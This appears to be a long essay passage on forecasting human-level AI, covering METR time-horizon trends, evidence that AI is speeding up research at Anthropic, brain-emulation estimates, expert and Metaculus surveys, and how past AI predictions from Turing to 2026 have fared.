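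The result also depends on how reliable the system has to be. An employer wouldn't keep someone who failed half her assignments. If *b* is 1, a system with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. Reaching 80% reliability on month-long tasks would take two more doublings than reaching 50%, which adds 8 to 14 months. Greenblatt required 80% reliability, assumed a doubling time of 170 days and started from the weaker models of August 2025, so his extrapolation reached month-long tasks only after four years.

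METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, because few of them take a person that long. If a system solves nearly all of the tasks, it fails too few to show where its success rate drops to half, and a handful of extra successes can change the estimate a lot. The extrapolation therefore covers a range in which nobody can currently check it well.

Software may also be a poor sample of human work. Automated tests can show immediately whether code works, which makes software easy to practise on and score. A teacher or a site manager gets slower and less clear feedback, and much of the job depends on people and places that no test set contains. In 2025 METR itself found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen. If horizons double every four months, that gap amounts to a lag of about two years.

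Even software extrapolations may be too optimistic. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that work inside OpenAI and Google is much messier than the tests, and that AI systems handle much shorter tasks there. The length of OpenAI's own research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart predict. This is better evidence about real jobs than a test score, but it covers only a few months. Employees may also hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

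### When AI speeds up AI research

Extending a trend in a straight line assumes that whatever drives progress stays the same. But AI systems now write much of the code for their successors. If each system speeds up the research that produces a better one, progress could accelerate.

Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because research also needs experiments, and these require computing power that faster coding doesn't provide. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project and waiting for experiments takes the rest. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 60% + 4% = 64% of the original time, so it goes only about 1.6 times as fast.

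A feedback loop can also have a limited effect. Suppose a 10% gain in research speed leads to better models, which add another 5%, which add another 2.5%, and so on. The total gain never exceeds 20%. If each gain instead led to another at least as large, the total would keep growing until something else ran out. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

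The most detailed forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a small group whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research in 2027. The group forecasts three milestones:

- *Automated Coder.* A leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher.* The company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
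- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI.* AI does virtually all cognitive tasks better than the best human experts, so it could automate all white-collar work.

All three concern performance. The last goes well beyond the human level in thinking but doesn't require a robot that can change a tyre.

The group first used METR's time horizon to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, but nobody knew how long a horizon it would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he required from three years to one because the latest model had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

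By August the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. This gives

log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2 doublings,

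or about 21 months, ending in spring 2028. But he thought the present uplift could be as low as 1.04, and starting from there takes almost 9 doublings and ends in 2030. The group also tried AI companies' revenue as a guide, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found the agreement encouraging. It is weak support, though, because the forecasters chose the inputs to all three by judgement, and they acknowledged that a wish to confirm their existing views may have influenced them.

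### The METR report and the dates for 2027

These forecasts changed sharply in November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, which implies that AI alone makes progress

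1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, for the same reason that faster coding speeds up a project only partly. They had not expected it. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up by November a chance of less than 4%.

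They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. "Research taste" in the table means skill at judging which experiments are worth running.

| What the method extends | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
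| The speed-up from each extra point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group now think this milestone will probably come in 2027. They see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows the work much, so a long pause of the kind Lifland wants would make them wrong without showing that the reasoning was bad.

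Most of the six methods rely on the same recent data from one company, so they are less independent than they appear in the table. The full model gives the earliest date, but Lifland and colleagues kept only the few runs that matched the speed-up, which the model had assigned a very low probability. They say they reached no strong conclusion about where the model failed, and an error they haven't found may make the remaining runs wrong about the future too.

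The figure of 1.9 is also uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI accounts for 80% of that smaller acceleration, AI makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic Has Not Put the Brakes on AI"), METR itself cautions, among other things, that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence.

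Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the removals. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say how much, and noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions on its own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports that people still control the research and use AI mainly as an assistant.

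The report is therefore good evidence that AI already speeds up research at one leading company, but much weaker evidence that this speed-up will lead to further speed-ups. It doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because a feedback loop that eventually levels off can still double the pace for a while. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

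The forecasts have also moved a lot. In February, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to 75%, and by November they thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons use different measures, so both may be right. But Lifland's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 mainly because of one report, and another report could move it back. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the same evidence seriously, puts the chance of reaching this milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50%. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) notes that many premises of such forecasts remain hotly contested.

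### When a human brain emulation might arrive

Brain emulation has no comparable record of steady improvement to extend, so forecasts of when it will happen come mostly from researchers' judgement. In May 2026 the Allen Institute in Seattle said that an emulation of a human brain was probably "a few decades away". It reported estimates of three to eight years, or 2029 to 2034, for emulating the whole brain of a fruit fly or a young zebrafish. One of its scientists, Anton Arkhipov, helped write the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, so these dates are not independent of that report.

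The date for the fly is ambitious, because current models reproduce a few reflexes but can't make the fly stand up. A date for humans is even harder to estimate. It depends on how long it takes to scan the brain, trace its wiring and learn how its synapses change.

By rough calculation, 20 of today's fast electron microscopes would take about four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is some 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years. Expansion microscopy might reduce this to around 16,000 if engineers can combine the best tissue preparation with the fastest optics, which nobody has yet done. A laboratory with 16,000 such microscopes, costing a few billion dollars, could then scan one human brain in a year.

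Experts have to correct the mistakes that software makes when it traces neurons. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers mapped in 2024, this took more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, correcting the tracing of all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people.

Researchers would also need the rules by which synapses change over hours and days, which no brain map contains. One way to find these rules is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and measure what happens inside. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and nobody knows whether a million would be enough.

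Advanced AI would help most with the tracing, which consists of recognising patterns in images. It could also design better experiments and faster simulations. The estimate of "a few decades" seems to be based on roughly the present pace of science, so it may be much too long if AI takes over scientific research within the next ten years.

AI can't speed up every step, though. Technicians or robots still have to preserve, stain and photograph the tissue, and the chemical steps alone take weeks. Neurons in a dish need months to mature. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the team later discovers that it failed to record some important molecule, it can't go back and record it. The team would want to copy at least one mouse, and probably several, before trying a human. Even with superhuman AI and around $10 billion, all this would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and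 more plausibly over a year.

On these estimates, a machine that performs as well as people will probably exist before one that works the way a brain does, and may make the second possible. The main exception would be a long halt in AI development during which brain research continued. Even with advanced AI, some testing would be slow. The only way to find out whether a copy still learns and remembers like the original after a year is to run it through a year of experience, and a program that barely keeps up with real time can't do that faster than a person can.

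## What experts predict, and how earlier predictions turned out

Surveyors have asked people who know the field when they expect human-level machines. Recent answers range from "they already exist" to the next century, and much of that spread comes from who answered and how the surveyors worded the question. Nearly all the surveys are about how well machines perform tasks. A few include questions about subjective experience, but no large survey includes one about when a machine will work like a brain or grow up like a child.

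### The main surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers 2,778 of them gave in October 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("The Tech Companies' Rebels Aren't the Only Ones Who Are Afraid").

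The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists and people in industry and policy. It also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Its latest figures on AGI are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had 24 researchers write a report on the future of their field. They drew on a survey with 475 respondents, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the survey's result on AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) ("Researchers Warn of the Biggest Risk of AI") describes a much smaller survey that the news site Cybernews ran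 in October 2026.

| Survey | When | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | October 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | When "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | October 2023 | 774 AI researchers | When machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2116 |
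| AI Impacts, repeat | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Tasks and occupations, as before | 50% by 2042 for tasks, 2098 for occupations |
| AAAI | Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 | Up to 475 people in AI research | Whether scaling up current approaches will produce AGI | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | Its expert panel | Whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
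| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | When AI will do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it didn't train for, as well as a well-trained person | 22.3% say it already does, 3.9% say it never will |

AI Impacts calls the first milestone high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as an AI system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

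The year 2050 in the table is easy to misread, because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

The experts also gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065, again assuming that AGI comes this century. These figures imply that the overall chance passes 50% in about 2057, though medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a median arrival year of 2047.

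HLMI is a harder target than this kind of AGI because it requires machines to do every task, including physical work, at a lower cost than human workers. Yet researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected HLMI by 2042, years before the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the easier target. The surveys asked different people, and one group also had to predict what a panel would agree on. Even so, precise forecasts should give the harder target a later date.

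### What the AAAI figure means

The 76% figure measures doubt about whether current approaches will lead to AGI, not about when AGI will arrive or whether it is possible. Someone who believes that current approaches will fail can still expect AGI soon if she thinks somebody will find a better one.

Many of the researchers who answered the Cybernews survey think this way. In total, 66% say that AGI already exists or expect it within five years, but 52.4% say that reaching it takes a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to about 118%, so at least 18% of the respondents hold both views.

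Current approaches have also changed since the AAAI survey. An international panel that reports every five years finds that scaling is running into limits of data and computing, according to *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026). Developers have moved towards models that reason and do more computing while they answer. So even if the 76% were right about the methods of 2024, their view may tell us little about those of 2026.

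Respondents to the AAAI survey also chose which of its 17 themes to answer questions on. AAAI (2025) reports that only 31% answered those on embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body, and warns that this group is self-selected. The group that answered on AGI probably is too. Three quarters of those who answered on embodied AI thought a body was important for the future of AI research. In its chapter on embodied AI, AAAI (2025) says that nobody can yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but it finds no intrinsic obstacle to building one.

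### All tasks or all occupations

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the predicted date for machines to be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people was 69 years later than the date for every task. This was the largest disagreement in the survey. The two questions seem equivalent, since an occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close together. In the 2024 survey they were still 56 years apart. Different respondents answered each question, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual gave inconsistent answers.

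Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large, but they point to differences in how they asked the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to say when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just pictured a machine doing surgery is likely to give a later date than somebody thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which may also have led them to give earlier dates.

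Respondents' dates for HLMI varied with how the question was asked. AI Impacts asked half of them in which years the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first half put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second half put it 34 years away. The 2047 forecast combines both sets of answers.

Surveyors can also misreport respondents' answers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of members would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute first reported this as a probability. But an expert could have answered 23% because they were sure that 23% of the panel would say "rapid", or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would. The institute corrected its wording after readers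 pointed this out.

Surveys are good evidence of roughly how soon researchers think human-level machines could come, but a ten-year difference between two surveys may be due entirely to how the questions were worded.

### From thousands of answers to one year

AI Impacts needs two more steps to get from individual answers to a date. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, *F*ᵢ(*t*), through them, which gives person *i*'s probability that HLMI will exist by year *t*. It then averages the curves of all *n* people:

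*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*).

The published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. Suppose that five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 80%, 40%, 20% and 15%. The average is 50%, so the published date would be 2047. But the median is only 40%, so a date based on the median would be later.

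Averaging also hides how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the spread in the Forecasting Research Institute's data to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Asking more experts makes the average more precise without reducing their individual uncertainty.

### Who answers

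Most people whom AI Impacts invites to its surveys don't reply. In 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 answers, about 10%, down from 15% in 2023. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. That is reassuring, but people within each group who find the subject exciting may still have been more likely to reply.

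Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample, because their employers publish less than they used to. If these researchers share their leaders' expectations, including more of them would make the predicted date earlier.

In all three surveys up to 2023, respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those whose first degree was from North America. Both groups could read the same research papers, so something other than knowledge of AI must explain part of the difference.

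The 50% date for HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys has also moved earlier each time, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. A forecaster who uses all her information shouldn't be able to predict which way her date will move, because if she expects to give an earlier one next year, she should give it now. The repeated moves suggest that researchers reacted to each advance after it happened. But they had earlier predicted many narrower milestones too soon. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the 2023 survey.

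### Forecasts of machines with experiences

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They told respondents to count only systems with at least a typical person's capacity to fare well or badly. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. Respondents put the chance that someone will eventually create one at 73%.

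| By the end of | Median probability that a digital mind exists |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Dividing 73% by 90% gives 81%, so these people think that if digital minds are possible, somebody will very probably make one.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. They recruited from research groups on digital minds, academic networks and AI safety organisations, and 18 of the 67 did research on digital minds. Someone who thinks only living things can have experiences has less reason to join such a group. So the 90% is poor evidence of what philosophers and neuroscientists in general believe.

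In 2025, Noemi Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues published a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers. The researchers still gave a 50% chance by 2050, as did a sample of the American public. This suggests that the selection of respondents didn't distort the date much. But since the public gave the same year, the researchers' specialist knowledge may not be helping them with this question.

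A digital mind need not be like a human being in any way except that it has experiences. It could lack a body and a childhood, and it could have feelings that no person has ever had. The respondents thought that brain simulations were the computer systems most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to come from machine learning. The median respondent thought that only 10% of digital minds would be designed for social contact with people. So most of these experts are predicting something that would meet one of the five targets for a machine just like a human being and might miss the other four.

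### Metaculus

Anyone can enter predictions on the forecasting website Metaculus and change them at any time. Two of its questions come close to asking about human-level AI. On 26 July 2026, the median prediction was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

The weaker milestone requires one system to pass a conversation test, answer some reading puzzles, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance test and learn an old video game. The stronger milestone includes a two-hour conversation test with experts, hard programming questions and assembling a complicated model car from its instructions. The model car task requires a skilful robot, which few other public forecasts of human-level AI do.

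About 1,900 people had answered the stronger question, and their median is 18 years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050, partly because a system could pass all four tests and still be worse than a good accountant or teacher at most of the job. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, and a question about AGI attracts people who already follow the subject.

### What company leaders and critics expect

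Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in an interview in October 2026 that AGI could arrive in two to three years. According to Tom's Guide, he thought in December 2025 that it could still be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or sooner. His estimate moved from 2030–2035 to 2028–2029 in ten months.

Hassabis sees unpublished results, so he knows things that most survey respondents don't. But his company sells AI, and a belief that AGI is near helps it attract investors and staff. He also admitted that he used some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the matter more seriously. He therefore has reasons to announce an early date whether or not it is accurate.

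Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has different interests. He left OpenAI and now warns about AI, so an early date makes his warnings more urgent. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported in October that he had moved his date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The headline makes the revision look new, but the article dates it to January 2026. By November he had reversed his view, and Mother Jones quotes him as saying that the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, "will be happening in 2027 after all".

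Ajeya Cotra, who calculated in 2020 that there was an even chance of transformative AI by about 2055, has also changed her view a great deal. In autumn 2026 she said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing a simple reading, and she agrees that the debate needs far more evidence. She now works at METR, which can study the inside of a company like Anthropic only with the company's permission.

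Voss reports a sceptical forecast from Tim Dettmers, who studies the efficiency of AI hardware. In December 2025, Dettmers predicted that progress would stall by 2027. He noted that one generation of Nvidia chips was 3 times as fast as the one before and used 1.7 times the power, while the next was 2.5 times as fast and power use again rose 1.7 times. The gain in speed per watt therefore fell from about 1.8 times to 1.5 times. This is a sound reason to expect more expensive computing power, but AI can also improve through better algorithms, which his figures don't cover.

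Critics have interests too. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models won't lead to AGI, and his reputation depends partly on being right. He calls claims that AGI is imminent "marketing".

### Predictions from 1950 to 2002

In 1950 Turing made one of the first forecasts that anybody can check. He predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with 10⁹ bits of memory would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, first published in 2025, interrogators identified GPT-4.5 correctly only 27% of the time. So his prediction came true about 25 years late, and it took a much bigger machine. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which also passed, needs more than 6,000 times as much memory as Turing specified just to hold its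 weights.

Herbert Simon's predictions were much less accurate. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, by 1985. In 2026 robots still fail at most household tasks.

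Simon's early programs proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. He seems to have assumed that if machines could do what educated people find hard, they would soon be able to do the rest of human work. Moravec's paradox explains why they couldn't. The mistake is relevant to current forecasts, which also rely heavily on machines' performance in mathematics and programming.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third were for 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar timeframes, as did people whose predictions had already failed. A timeframe of about twenty years is convenient because it is short enough to interest people but long enough that the prediction won't be checked for a long time.

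Recent surveys also put AGI roughly twenty years away. The AI Impacts date was 24 years away in 2023 and 18 years away in 2024, and in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's date was 2050, 24 years away. This similarity to earlier predictions is a weak reason to distrust the surveys. If forecasters always put AGI twenty years away, their predicted date would get later over time, but the AI Impacts date has become earlier, and it was 45 years away when the series began.

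In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. The loser's share of the $20,000 stake goes to a charity chosen by the winner. Three judges will each have a two-hour written conversation with the machine and with each of three people. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

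Kapor thought a machine would fail because people draw on a lifetime of bodily experience, relationships and feelings when they talk. Kurzweil thought computers would be powerful enough by then and that engineers would have learned enough about the brain to program them. AI companies have built programs that come close to passing without learning much about the brain. But Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted only 15 minutes, and a two-hour conversation with a judge who is trying to win a bet is much harder. If Kurzweil wins, a machine will have met the target of behaving indistinguishably from a person in text, but it may still lack a body, relationships and feelings.

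### Recent forecasts scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders mostly predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd estimates that developments they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

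| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the FrontierMath test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

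Todd's forecasts in the table were higher than most people's, so most other forecasters missed by more. He gives two reasons for his own mistakes. He expected progress, which had sped up in 2024, to slow partway back to its earlier trend. He also treated small gains in low scores as minor, though a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and four more doublings bring the score to 64%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar mistake in spring 2026, when it predicted the longest time horizon that any AI system would reach at 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model, nearly the predicted level with more than seven months of the year left.

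Mathematics surprised people most. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The superforecasters score 0.95 and the experts 0.84, while somebody who had said 50% would have scored 0.25. A single bad score proves little, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen.

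Forecasts may turn out to have been further off about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved math problems with a prize of a million dollars each. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve one was about 2054. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't confirmed it, which could take years, so it is too early to judge the forecasts by it.

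Todd's results seem to conflict with AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions. By 4 September it had graded five predictions and marked four wrong. In three of those four, Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei said AI would soon write 90% of code. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years.

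Much of the conflict comes from the scoring. The website counts a prediction that comes true nine months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right. His method is more useful for somebody planning ten years ahead. Hinton's prediction about radiologists still fails by that method, because they are still at work ten years later. The website also picks what it calls the loudest predictions, and bold claims get more attention than careful ones.

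Todd has a stake in his conclusion, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030 and critics accused him of believing company hype. He does report his own errors, including giving AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. He also says that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

### What short-run accuracy shows about the long run

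A good recent record is a reason to trust a forecaster more, but how much more depends on the question. Before the Olympiad result, the experts had given it a probability of 8.6%, about 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. By Bayes's rule for updating beliefs on evidence, somebody who had trusted the two groups equally should now put the odds that the experts have the better understanding at 3.7 to 1, a probability of 79%. This applies to AI's progress in mathematics. It would apply to robots only if whatever the experts understood better about mathematics also governs progress in robotics.

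The outcomes of most questions in Todd's comparison depended on the same thing, the faster progress of language models since 2024. Anyone who correctly guessed that it would continue would have done well on nearly all of them, so their correct answers are closer to one success than to several. A forecaster who always predicts fast progress will also look skilled whenever progress is fast. To tell skill from luck, we would need to see who correctly predicted a slowdown.

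Many long-range forecasts from the early decades of AI, including Simon's, were far too early, while forecasts for the past 18 months were mostly too late. Simon took success at a few intellectual tasks as a sign that machines would soon do everything. Recent forecasters underestimated how fast machines would improve at intellectual tasks, but that doesn't make Simon's inference sound. Anyone who concludes from Todd's results that every AGI date should be earlier is assuming that progress in tests will carry over to jobs, bodies and lasting learning.

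The recent results are strong evidence against confident claims that human-level performance on cognitive tasks is many decades away. People who expected slow progress have repeatedly underestimated it. The results are much weaker evidence that a robot will soon match a plumber, because almost none of the scored questions involved physical work.

Forecasters have no track record on machines that resemble people in mechanism or experience. Nobody can score a prediction about digital minds without an agreed way to recognise them. Predictions about copying brains are easier to check. The dates the Allen Institute reported for copying the brain of a fly or a young zebrafish are close enough that the people who predicted them can find out whether they were right.
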